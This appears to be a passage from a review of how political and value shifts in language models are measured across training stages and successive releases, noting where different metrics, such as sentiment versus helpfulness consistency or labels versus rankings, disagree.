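*The Neutral Mask* (2026) pushed the activity of a base model and its instruction-tuned version along directions linked to policy issues, and compared the resulting text with an internal partisan score. The base model's text became partisan while the tuned model's stayed balanced, which is evidence of what training changed. The internal score moved by exactly the same amount in both models, but it had to, because the change in that score depends only on the directions and not on what the model writes. The match therefore adds little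 evidence, although the paper takes it as a sign that training left the partisan structure intact.

A shift caused by a prompt can also appear under one scheme but not another. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* gave models demographic roles to play. The models' questionnaire ratings changed in ways that matched real human differences, but the probabilities they gave to possible replies to users showed no such shifts. If training worked the same way, a questionnaire could overstate how much it changed a model's everyday answers.

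### Successive releases

Comparisons of commercial releases show similar disagreements. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on pairs of politically contrasting prompts for consistent sentiment and, separately, for consistent helpfulness. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, consistency of sentiment rose from 31.9% to 35.4%, while consistency of helpfulness fell from 72.3% to 50.8%. The newer model therefore treats the two sides more evenly by the first score and less evenly by the second, and averaging the scores hides this disagreement.

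Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 using the same scripted conversations and judge. The releases differed in which users received an answer and in the content of those answers. A single average would have combined these two differences.

The clearest example of categories changing more than rankings comes from paper reviews. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models review identical research papers with identical prompts. The share of papers that Claude Opus 5.5 would accept was 68 percentage points lower than the share for Opus 4.6. But in a second batch of papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. The newer model was much stricter but ranked papers in a broadly similar order. A three-way label for opinions could change just as sharply if a new release had a slightly higher threshold for taking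 a side.

### Which conclusions held?

| Conclusion | Second measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on an uneven mixture of opinions moves a model towards the larger group | Full answer distributions | Held |
| Training exaggerates the mixture | Full answer distributions | Held but smaller, and both scores can exaggerate |
| Some training paths exaggerate it more than others | Full answer distributions | The ranking may change |
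| OLMo 3 keeps gaining preferences after SFT | Survival under new scenarios | Changed: stable preferences hardly grew |
| SFT on WildChat makes a model neutral on immigration | Separate labels for balance and refusal | Not tested on the model's answers |
| Preference optimization on standard data changes values little | Graded intensity | Not tested |
| DPO and GRPO can make an existing preference hard to remove | Full answer distributions | Not tested |

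None of these studies used both three-way labels and a graded rubric to score the same free-text answers from successive checkpoints, so it is still unknown how much of a value shift during training the labels miss.
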